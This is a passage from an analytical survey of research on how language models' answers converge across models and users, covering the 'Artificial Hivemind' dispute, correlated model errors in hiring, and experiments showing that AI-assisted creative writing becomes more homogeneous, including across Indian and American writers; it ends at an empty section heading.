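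Steering a model toward a group of people also risks stereotyping them. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can lead to stereotypes that flatten the differences among a group's members. If a religious community is split 60/40 on an issue and a model steered toward it gives the majority view 98% of the time, outsiders will think its members nearly all agree.

Tests of steerability can reward this mistake. In the political survey experiment, the model succeeded if it gave the group's majority position, which as few as 65% of the group might hold. A model with a perfect score could therefore misrepresent up to 35% of the group. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) makes the related point that a system can include some knowledge from every group and still omit most of what each group's members know.

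### When everyone should get the same answer

Some questions that divide the public have settled answers. Many people doubt that vaccines are safe, and a model that matched the population would tell a similar share of its users that vaccines aren't safe. Sorensen and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of distributional pluralism, since a common opinion can be harmful. Presenting both sides doesn't solve the problem, because it can suggest that a refuted claim is still in dispute. For example, one of the 434 questions that Lake and colleagues used was about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and a plain no is a better answer to it than a balanced discussion.

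Urgent advice shouldn't vary either. If 2% of a model's responses tell someone with crushing chest pain to wait until morning, those responses don't represent a minority viewpoint worth protecting.

Another argument for uniformity is political. If a model tells conservatives that a higher minimum wage will cost jobs and tells progressives that it won't, both groups become more confident and at least one is misinformed. Giving everyone the same account of the evidence at least gives them a shared basis for argument. This limits how far a model should adapt to what it infers about a user, so a vegan should get different recipes from other users but the same information about protein.

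A model can handle a contested question better by separating its factual parts from those that depend on values. Whether a car ban reduces shop revenue is a matter of evidence, and a model should report the evidence the same way to everyone, including how uncertain it is. How much lost revenue cleaner air is worth depends on values, so a minority view on it isn't a mistake. In other cases, people disagree only because the question is vague. Kirsten and colleagues give the example "Which continent is the most diverse?" The answer depends on the kind of diversity, so a model can resolve the ambiguity by asking which kind the person means.

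Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Taken literally, the second condition admits any popular misconception, so they allow developers to add restrictions. The first condition is more useful for factual questions because it keeps a hypothesis that has some evidence, even if only a few specialists hold it. The number of people who agree matters more for questions of value, but someone still has to decide what share of the population is significant.

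One proposal is to choose a jury that represents the people affected and train on its members' separate judgments. The developer must still decide whether to maximize the jury's average satisfaction, which favors majorities, or the satisfaction of its least satisfied member. Another proposal is to look for consensus between people who often disagree, as Twitter's Community Notes does, an example Sorensen and colleagues mention. This test suits factual corrections, but neither the case for a car ban nor the case against it would pass.

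Dierking and colleagues propose that developers state a target share for each perspective and penalize a model for departing from it. They prove that the best model's log-odds are then a weighted average of the target's log-odds and those from ordinary training. Suppose ordinary training gives perspective A 98.3% of the answers and the target is 60%. A then gets 90% with equal weights, and 68% with nine-tenths of the weight on the target. In practice, they apply the target across all the prompts that raise an issue, so the model doesn't have to vary its answer when someone repeats a question.

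The method has been tested in only two small experiments so far, and it leaves the choice of target to the developer. But a developer that sets no target still decides how often users hear the case against the ban, through its choice of raters and β, and is less likely to know how often that is.

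## The same open question put to many models: the "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

A resident who suspects that one assistant only ever argues for the car ban can ask another company's assistant, but that helps only if the second model tends to give different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a large scale and concluded that different models give strikingly similar answers even to open questions. It won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined three of the paper's central results and concluded that the published evidence doesn't establish that the answers are so similar. They reproduced one of the paper's main measurements almost exactly, so the dispute is mostly about what to compare the numbers with.

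### What Jiang and colleagues measured

"Artificial Hivemind" draws its queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o filtered 37,426 short English requests to GPT-4 and kept the 26,070 that were open-ended, meaning they allow several good answers. About 58% of these ask for creative content, and 15% ask for ideas.

Jiang and colleagues measured similarity on only 100 of these queries, which people had checked. They gave the queries to more than 70 models and drew 50 responses per query from each model at temperature 1. They report detailed results for 25 of the models. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same query had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Responses to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

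Responses from different models were nearly as similar as responses from the same model. GPT-4o's responses had an average similarity of 0.88 with each other, 0.81 with DeepSeek-V3's, and 0.75 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Some responses from different models also shared phrases. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a description of a collection of iPhone cases, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models also produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, though this is less surprising because both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

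The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted all 1,250 responses from the 25 models in two dimensions, with similar responses close together. They described the result as two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### One river and a long tail

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They asked for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, such as love, silence and the Internet, and collected 9,000 responses. Their first objection is to the map. Its two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation among the embeddings, and capturing 90% took at least 60 dimensions. Groups that are far apart in the full space can therefore overlap on the map.

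Three kinds of clustering program, working with many more dimensions, all found more than two clusters for every topic. But they disagreed on how many, with results between 4 and 52, so the number of clusters isn't a very useful measure. The content of the metaphors is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 record what each response compared time to. They did the same for 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them from 43 of the original study's models.

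| Time is compared to | 15 newer models | 43 models from the original study |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | at most 4.5% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

(The shares for the newer models add up to more than 100% because some responses contain several metaphors.)

So the description of two clusters was wrong. The responses have one dominant image, the river, and a long tail of rarer ones, including the weaver. This doesn't lessen the concern about sameness, because a pool that is 80% to 90% rivers is more concentrated than two clusters of similar size would be. Much of the tail comes from 132 responses, mostly from five of the models, that gave several metaphors each. Among responses that gave only one metaphor, the river's share rises to 85%, and the effective number of images falls from 6.2 to 1.9.

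Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute this concentration. They argue that the tail matters because it shows the models can already produce other images, which a better prompt might bring out.

They also found that, of the 12 topics, time had the least variety within each model's responses and the third least across all the models together. Over all 12 topics, the most common idea made up about 48% of the responses that the labeling program could classify. That is still a lot for a single idea, but someone who asks for a metaphor about another topic will usually get more variety than the famous example suggests.

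### How similar two different ideas look

The second objection concerns the 0.8 threshold. A similarity score means little without a null, the range of scores we would expect if the models weren't converging. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of responses to different queries, which could pair a blurb for an invented religion with an account of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Any two people answering the same question in the same language would also look very similar by that standard.

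Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter null, using pairs of responses that answer the same query with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified different ideas by having a language model label the responses and, separately, by clustering their embeddings.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different queries | 0.11 | 0.05% |
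| Same query, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same query, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same query, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | not reported | 61% |

The 61% in the last row comes from a test with a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the share under ordinary settings was at least as high. It is about two to three times the share for pairs with different ideas. This excess is the part of the effect that remains under the stricter null.

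The excess implies a lot of repetition. Even if every pair with the same idea scored above 0.8, raising the total from 32% to 61% would require 43% of all pairs to share an idea, and raising it from 20% would require 52%. This estimate is rough because the rows come from different query sets and sampling settings.

This excess is also weak evidence of a hivemind. The pairs behind the 61% come from the same model, while the pairs with different ideas come from a pool of 43 models, so the comparison mainly shows that individual models repeat themselves. The share of river metaphors across models is better evidence that they resemble each other.

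Jiang and colleagues also measured how thoroughly the models' responses mix. For each query, they took the 50 most similar of 1,250 responses and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own kind of answer, all 50 would come from one model. The average was about eight, which they interpreted as strong convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that 50 responses picked at random would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 writers who think independently.

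The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of human answers to the same queries. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. To check, Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the prompts, but they didn't report the results because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

Jiang and colleagues' October 2026 revision is more cautious on several of these points. It describes the two groups of time metaphors as regions that stand out on the map, and says that responses to different queries only give a sense of the scale. The original said models need better training to preserve variety, whereas the revision treats training as one part of the solution, along with sampling methods. But the revision doesn't cite Schaeffer and colleagues, respond to their stricter null or compare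 the models' answers with people's.

### Models compared with people

Two other studies do include people. Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people in *We're Different, We're the Same*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. The tasks were to list unusual uses for an object, such as a fork; to build a chain of up to 20 words from a starting word, with each word prompted by the one before; and to name ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

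The main comparison used seven models from seven companies, so that closely related models wouldn't inflate the similarity. The table shows the average distance in meaning between two models' answers and between two people's answers.

| Test | Two models | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chain of words | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The models' individual answers were about as original as the people's, slightly more so on two of the tests and slightly less on the third.

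In a small follow-up on uses for objects, choosing models from different companies hardly increased the variety. The average distance was 0.445 between models from different companies and 0.441 between five of Meta's Llama models.

Differences in form can distort such scores, since longer texts tend to look more alike. Wenger and Kenett therefore adjusted their prompt until the models' answers were about as long as people's, and also compared only the one-word answers. The gap shrank but didn't disappear, with distances of 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people. *IDEAFix* (2026) found a similar pattern in brainstorming, where some prompts made individual ideas more novel but different models' ideas remained alike.

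*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. It asked models for one-word replies to requests such as "Name a tree" in 96 categories. The first version, from July 2026, covered 44 models, and the October version covers 105, with eight attempts per model and category.

Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer had a share of at least 80%. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The one-word requirement didn't cause this agreement, because oak came first just as often when Parikh removed the requirement. It did change the results in some categories of famous names, such as painters, where the most common answer was Picasso with the requirement and Vincent van Gogh without it.

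For 20 of the categories, psychologists had already recorded the first answers that people gave. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. When asked to name a tree, only 31% of the people said oak. Three randomly chosen models would all say oak about 86% of the time, compared with 3% for three people.

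The models almost never gave some common human answers. Orange was the first fruit that came to mind for 14% of the people, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange. The main exception was countries. Two-thirds of the people, who were American students, named the United States, while the models hardly ever did.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched. The people answered about two decades earlier and were listing as many examples as they could, and the 20 categories tend to have an obvious first answer. Pooling eight answers per model also mixes repetition within models with agreement between them. To separate the two, Parikh gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with enough data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people, so the models share favorites more than the people do.

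Some narrow models repeatedly give an answer that differs from most models' usual one. When asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight attempts, while most models usually named cheddar. But these differences are limited, because models that don't give the most common answer often give the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup were mustard.

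### Where the shared answers come from

Word frequency alone can't explain why the models agree, though learning from similar text might. Parikh calculated that picking among the models' answers by word frequency would produce their top answer only 12% of the time on average, whereas the models gave it 63% of the time. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers.

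Open models with published training stages offer a better clue. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.1 gave the other models' most common answer 23% of the time as a base model, 54% after imitation training, and 57% at the end of post-training. Parikh also gave the base models a short list of popular answers for each category and checked which one they ranked as most likely. It was the most common answer in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Imitation training didn't raise this share, so it seems to concentrate a model's output on an answer that the base model already ranked first.

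"Serendipity" may have a different origin. The base version of Olmo 3.1 never chose it in 199 attempts, but after imitation training it was the most common choice, at 14%. The training examples include a simulated tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity". This is only a correlation, but it suggests how a quirk of one model could spread to others trained on its output.

Jiang and colleagues suspect that reward models also contribute. They collected 31,250 ratings, with 25 people judging each response or pair of responses. People often disagreed about which answer was better or rated several answers about equally, and the reward models' scores matched the human ratings least well on these answers. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training can teach the language model to stop giving the other. However, correlations usually fall when the items compared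 are nearly equal, so part of the mismatch is a statistical effect.

### Second opinions and shared mistakes

It does little harm if every model names the same tree, and agreement is welcome when the answer is right. Similarity does more harm when models share mistakes, as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Ding's data. The studies of metaphors and trees can't show how often models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this in more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

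Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of the questions, and they pick the same wrong option on a third of those. Suppose instead that the second model is wrong on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, so both are wrong on 12% of the questions, and that they pick the same wrong option on those at the rate Kim and colleagues found.

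| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Chance of error when the two agree | 2% | 9% |

A person who trusts an answer because two models agree on it is wrong 2% of the time in the first case, where the models are independent, and 9% of the time in the second, where they are not. Both rates are better than the 20% error rate of a single model, but someone who assumes independence in the second case will underestimate the risk of error by a factor of more than four.

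Job applicants have a similar problem, except that they don't choose the models. Suppose 1,000 qualified people all apply to the same five employers, and each employer's screening wrongly rejects 400 of them.

| Screening at the five employers | Rejected by each employer | Rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated methods | 400 | 10 |
| Five models with some shared faults | 400 | 201 |
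| One shared model | 400 | 400 |

In the middle row, all five models reject the same 200 people, and each also rejects a random quarter of the other 800. The average applicant gets three acceptances in every row, so no employer would notice a difference by looking at its own records, but applying elsewhere doesn't help the people in the last column.

Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar systems algorithmic monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed measuring its effect by dividing the number of people who fail everywhere by the number expected if the decisions were independent. In this example, the ratio is about 20 for the models with some shared faults and 39 for the single shared model.

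These figures depend on each model being consistent. If the shared model rejected a random 40% of qualified applicants each time it ran, only about 10 people would fail at all five employers, the same number as if the employers used unrelated methods. Within one company, consistency is as desirable in hiring as it is for refunds. But when many companies use the same model, it also means that the same people are rejected every time. Employers can preserve second chances by using different methods that are each consistent, which is better than rejecting people at random.

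A shared model can be worse for employers too, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). For example, suppose two firms take turns hiring one person each from two good applicants and one poor one. A shared algorithm ranks the poor applicant first 10% of the time and second 30% of the time. The firms hire the top two people on its list, so the poor applicant gets a job 40% of the time.

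Human reviewers make slightly more mistakes, ranking the poor applicant first 12% of the time and second 32% of the time. If each firm relies on its own reviewers, the first firm hires the poor applicant 12% of the time. When it hires a good applicant instead, the other good applicant and the poor one remain, and the second firm's reviewers prefer the poor one 28% of the time. Overall, the poor applicant gets a job about 37% of the time, less often than with the more accurate algorithm. The second firm benefits because its reviewers judge the remaining applicants afresh, whereas with the shared algorithm it would take the next name on the list the first firm used.

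## Short stories and brainstorming: better individual work, more similar collections

A judge preferred the stories written by Olmo 3's assistants to the base model's, but the assistants' stories resembled each other more. People who write with a model's help could likewise produce stories that are better but more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* by having 293 people in the United Kingdom each write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults.

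Ninety-five writers worked alone, 100 could press a button to get one story idea, and the remaining 98 could get up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence plot summary from GPT-4. Writers couldn't change the prompt or paste the idea into their story. 88% of those with the button used it at least once.

Another 600 people rated the stories for novelty and usefulness on nine-point scales, before learning which writers had access to AI. In this study, a useful story suits its audience and could become a published book. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for writers with access to AI than for writers who worked alone.

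| Rating | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, all writers | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, all writers | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Novelty, less creative writers | +6.3% | +10.7% |
| Usefulness, less creative writers | +5.5% | +11.5% |

The less creative writers are those who scored low on a test that asks for ten unrelated words, which Wenger and Kenett also gave to language models. With up to five AI ideas, these writers also produced stories that raters found up to 27% better written and 23% more enjoyable. They caught up with the most creative writers, whose ratings hardly changed. Writers with access to AI didn't notice the improvement and rated their own stories no higher than writers without access rated theirs.

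Doshi and Hauser measured similarity as the cosine between each story's embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in its group, multiplied by 100. Access to one idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The paper also expresses these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.10-point range between the lowest and highest scores among unaided writers' stories, so the percentages don't mean that the stories were about 10% more alike.

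The extra similarity probably came from GPT-4's ideas, since the stories of writers with access to AI were about 4 points closer to its plot summaries than those of unaided writers. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because a writer whose story improves has a reason to use AI again, while the loss of variety affects everyone who reads the stories.

### Combined results from many experiments

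de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that people who used generative AI produced more similar work. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at *d* = 0.334. This is the difference between the two groups' average similarity, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a group. If the scores are normally distributed, a random score from the AI group is higher than a random score from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

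The effect was statistically significant, and publication bias didn't explain it. It was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation, and weaker when they listed creative uses for something like a paperclip. In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) suggests that people rely more on a model's predictable suggestions when an answer has to meet specific requirements.

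Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, had earlier estimated a much larger loss of diversity, but from much less evidence.

| | de Rooij and Biskjaer | Holzner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Results on diversity | 61 | 6 |
| Studies they came from | 19 | 4 |
| Loss of diversity, in standard deviations | 0.33 | 0.86 (95% interval 0.40 to 1.33) |

Two of the six results came from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Removing one outlier reduces the estimate to 0.66. Another of the four studies compared 59 people with 60 models, so it may have addressed a different question, namely how varied stories are when models write them alone. The smaller estimate is therefore more credible, but the effect varies too much between experiments for any single number to describe it well.

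Holzner and colleagues also found that, across 21 results, people with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than people without it (95% interval 0.02 to 0.53). Members of the general public gained about 0.65 standard deviations, while academics and business professionals showed no clear gain. This resembles Doshi and Hauser's finding that less creative writers benefit most.

The gain of 0.27 and the loss of 0.33 are in different units, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The gain is a fraction of the spread in creativity ratings, and the loss is a fraction of the spread in similarity scores.

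### Choosing the best of 30 ideas

Whether better individual ideas are worth the loss of variety depends on how people use the ideas. Suppose a company asks 30 employees for one product idea each and will develop only the best. If the employees work unaided, their ideas are independent, and quality is normally distributed, the best idea will average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean.

Now suppose that AI improves every idea by an amount $g$, but also makes the ideas' qualities correlate with each other at $\rho$. The average quality of the best idea becomes

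$$g + 2.04\sqrt{1-\rho} .$$

A correlation of $\rho$ means that all 30 ideas have this share of the variance in common. If they all use the same bad theme from the model, all the ideas are worse, and choosing between them can't correct for that. The company can benefit only from the remaining differences, which have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

| 30 ideas | Average idea | Best idea, on average |
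|---|---|---|
| Without AI, independent | 0 | 2.04 |
| With AI, correlation 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.44 |
| With AI, correlation 0.43 | 0.5 | 2.04 |
| With AI, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.94 |

The average employee does better with AI in every case, but the company does worse once the correlation exceeds about 0.43. This threshold falls from about 0.68 for five ideas to about 0.28 for a thousand, because larger collections depend more on rare outliers.

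With the smaller gain of 0.27 that Holzner and colleagues measured, the threshold correlation for 30 ideas falls to 0.25. None of these studies reports how strongly the ideas' qualities correlate. They measured similarity of content, and two stories about the same sea monster can differ a lot in quality. But an increase in similarity of less than one point out of 100, as in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, makes a correlation as high as 0.25 seem unlikely. A correlation of 0.1 would lower the quality of the best idea by only 0.10 standard deviations, so the company would still end up with a better best idea.

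The assumption that AI improves every idea equally is a bigger problem, because the most creative writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment gained almost nothing, and they are the ones most likely to write the best of 30 stories. The measured effects suggest that AI makes little difference to an editor who publishes only one story out of 30. If the editor publishes all 30, the stories are better on average but slightly less varied.

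### When AI ideas increase variety

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which AI ideas had the opposite effect on variety. More than 800 volunteers each completed up to five rounds. In each round, they saw examples of creative uses for a different everyday object, such as a tire or a shoe, and suggested a new use. In some rounds the examples came only from earlier participants, and in others they also included a few or many ideas from ChatGPT.

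In the rounds with many AI ideas, volunteers produced ideas that differed more from each other, and this variety also grew faster during the experiment. The individual ideas were no more creative. Seeing only a few AI ideas had no clear effect, and labeling AI ideas as such had no clear effect overall.

The results may differ because the comparison conditions did. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers saw no examples. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, volunteers saw ideas from earlier participants even in the rounds without AI, and those participants had seen ideas from people before them. People imitate each other too, so the AI ideas may have helped by introducing something from outside this chain. The volunteers also had no instructions to use the examples, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers asked for theirs. Holzner and colleagues used the Ashkinaze experiment to compare people's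 creativity with AI's but left it out of their diversity estimate, which is another reason to think that estimate is too high.

The share of people who use AI also matters. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measure a collection's diversity as the average distance in meaning between two of its texts. If a share $x$ of people use AI, the diversity is

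$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_H + x^2 D_A + 2x(1-x)\,D_{HA} ,$$

where $D_H$ is the average distance between two unaided texts, $D_A$ is the distance between two AI-assisted texts, and $D_{HA}$ is the distance between one of each.

Suppose these distances are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.65. If nobody uses AI, diversity is 0.60. If 20% of people use AI, diversity rises slightly, to 0.604, because the AI-assisted texts are unlike the rest. It falls to 0.55 when half of the people use AI and to 0.30, half its original level, when everyone does.

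Nguyen and colleagues also collected answers to eight creative tasks. When asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one, people suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a cloud moving across the galaxy, and aliens draining the stars' energy. Three answers from a Qwen3 model all involved dark matter: a sheet of it, a sheet of organisms resembling it, and a living wave of it. In most conditions, people's answers were more varied when they worked with a mixture of five models and many personas (characters described for a model to adopt) than when they worked with this one model.

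*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) argues that the loss of variety came from Doshi and Hauser's design, which gave all writers on a given topic responses to the same short prompt. The paper repeated the core experiment with deliberately varied plot ideas and concluded that working with AI doesn't have to make stories more similar. But few people who ask a chatbot for a plot will think to give it an unusual persona first, so the original design may be closer to ordinary use.

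### After people stop using AI

If people learn a model's habits, their ideas could stay similar even when they work without it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested this with 61 university students, who completed two creative tasks a day for a week. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first and last days, and 31 of the students used it on the five days between. A month later, the students listed uses for a sponge, again without ChatGPT.

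The students who used ChatGPT did much better while they had it. On the sixth day, the total novelty score of their ideas averaged 39.8, compared with 14.8 for the other group. On the seventh day, when neither group used ChatGPT, the scores were 17.6 and 13.0, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The similarity lasted longer. The two groups' ideas were about equally similar on the first day, with average scores of 0.35 and 0.36. A month later, the former ChatGPT users scored 0.39 and the others 0.33. This is weak evidence because it comes from one task and about 30 people per group. The group that never used ChatGPT also had scores ranging from 0.30 to 0.48 on different days, a much larger difference than the one Liu and colleagues attribute to ChatGPT.

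*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also reports that people's ideas remained more similar after they lost access to a model. In its experiments, AI helped people while they had it but may have made their later unaided work worse. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of lasting similarity in the few studies that tested for it, but they call this evidence preliminary.

### Which part of the work people do

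Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, split the writing of a short story into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories, a different person did each step. For others, GPT-4 Turbo did all six. Separate raters gave the human stories an average of 4.35 out of 7 for creativity and the AI stories 5.10. The human stories varied much more, with an average distance of 0.53 between stories from the same prompt, compared with 0.19 for the AI stories.

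Some of the AI stories shared an entire plot. In two separate chains from the same prompt, a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. When revising, the AI mostly reworded or expanded the existing text, while people more often cut or changed parts of the plot.

Some of the variety in the human stories came from not following the prompt. One person's draft was about a young man sleeping on a bench, although the prompt was about an AI becoming conscious. The next person turned the scene into the AI's first experience of having a body, and the creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. The revision improved the story partly by making it more like the others.

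The human ratings also varied about twice as much as the AI ratings, judging by the published confidence intervals. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the best of 30 human stories and the best of 30 AI stories would be about equally good, even though the average AI story is clearly better.

Li and colleagues then gave one type of step to people and left the rest to the AI.

| Work done by people | Diversity of the final stories |
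|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Human reviewers added little variety because the AI often didn't follow their advice. People who wrote the draft added more, but the AI's later revisions removed much of it. More of the variety from human plans survived because the AI kept most of their plot elements. Human revisions added the most variety because no AI step followed them in the final round. The stories that people revised also had the lowest average creativity rating, 4.54, though the differences between the four arrangements weren't statistically significant.

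In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, variety also depended on whether the AI or the person supplied the ideas. When the AI suggested ideas and people wrote the answers, scientific hypotheses were more varied than those written without AI, and stories were slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the answers, both were less varied. The slight drop for stories in the first case is consistent with the small effect Doshi and Hauser found, since their writers also received only ideas and wrote the text themselves.

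People may also restore variety if they have time to keep working on a text. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) criticizes earlier experiments for limiting how people could use AI and ignoring their incentives. In its more open-ended setting, writers gradually moved away from the AI's first suggestions and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity.

A second assistant might help too. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people each write two short essays, in five minutes each. One group had no help, another had one assistant (either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), and a third had both, with different roles. For an argumentative essay, for example, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence.

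| Help | Gain in quality (five-point scale) | Similarity of main points |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.735 |
| One assistant | 0.33 | 0.748 |
| Two assistants | 0.23 | 0.737 |

With two assistants, the essays were about as varied as with none. But the evidence that two assistants are better than one is weak, because chance would produce a difference in similarity at least this large about 6.5% of the time. Kumar and colleagues also changed both the number of models and their roles, so it isn't clear which would be responsible for any difference. People with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused more often than people with one, and found the help less useful.

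In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, copying the AI's answer gave the largest gain in quality for the least effort, but it also reduced diversity the most. Users may therefore not choose the ways of using AI that protect variety.

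## Writers in India and the United States using the same AI suggestions

The people who borrowed plot ideas from GPT-4 for their short stories all lived in the United Kingdom. When writers come from different countries, the same suggestions may suit one group better, and the other group may do most of the changing as their writing becomes more similar. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, each of whom had lived in their country since birth.

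Each person wrote four texts in English, each at least 50 words long. Three were about a favorite food, a favorite public figure and a favorite festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. For 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words in gray after the cursor whenever they paused. They could accept the words with the tab key or keep typing. The others wrote without suggestions.

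| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time per text with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 31% |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
| Texts in which the writer changed an accepted suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

According to the paper's summary, Americans gained more from the suggestions, but this is true only per accepted suggestion. The difference in time saved wasn't statistically significant. Indian writers accepted more suggestions to get about the same benefit, which could mean that the suggestions suited them less, or only that each extra suggestion helps less than the one before.

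The evidence on editing is weaker than it looks. Agarwal and colleagues call the four-point difference significant, but their test treated 100 random resamplings of the same texts as new data. With only 144 Indian texts and 116 American ones, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

### Who moved toward whom

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the embedding similarity of every pair of texts on the same topic. AI suggestions made texts within each country more alike, by 0.26 standard deviations in India and 0.33 in the United States. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations.

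These figures don't show which group changed more. Suppose writing style is a position on a line, with Americans at 0 and Indians at 10, and suggestions pull every writer halfway toward the model's default style.

| | Default at 5 | Default at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans move to | 2.5 | 1 |
| Indians move to | 7.5 | 6 |
| Gap when both groups use AI | 5 | 5 |
| Gap when only Indians use AI | 7.5 | 6 |
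| Gap when only Americans use AI | 7.5 | 9 |

The gap between the groups halves in both cases, but when the default is at 2, Indians move four times as far as Americans. The last two rows differ only in that case, so comparing AI-assisted texts from one country with unaided texts from the other can show which group moved more.

In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions brought Indian writers' texts closer to unaided American texts by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writers' texts closer to unaided Indian texts by 0.12. This fits a model whose default style is nearer to American writing. But the Indian writers also used more of the suggested text, which would have moved their writing further even if the default were exactly halfway between the two styles. The sizes of these shifts are uncertain too, because the significance tests treat thousands of text pairs from 118 people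 as independent.

A simple program that guessed the writer's country from a text's embedding was right for 91% of texts written without suggestions and 84% of those written with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, barely above the 55% it would get by always guessing India. The emails weren't about dishes or festivals, so a change of subject doesn't fully explain the convergence. Corrected grammar probably doesn't explain it either, since the number of errors in the Indian texts didn't fall significantly. With suggestions, Indian writers used a wider range of words in each text, about the same as the Americans, even as the texts became more alike.

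### What the festival and food texts lost

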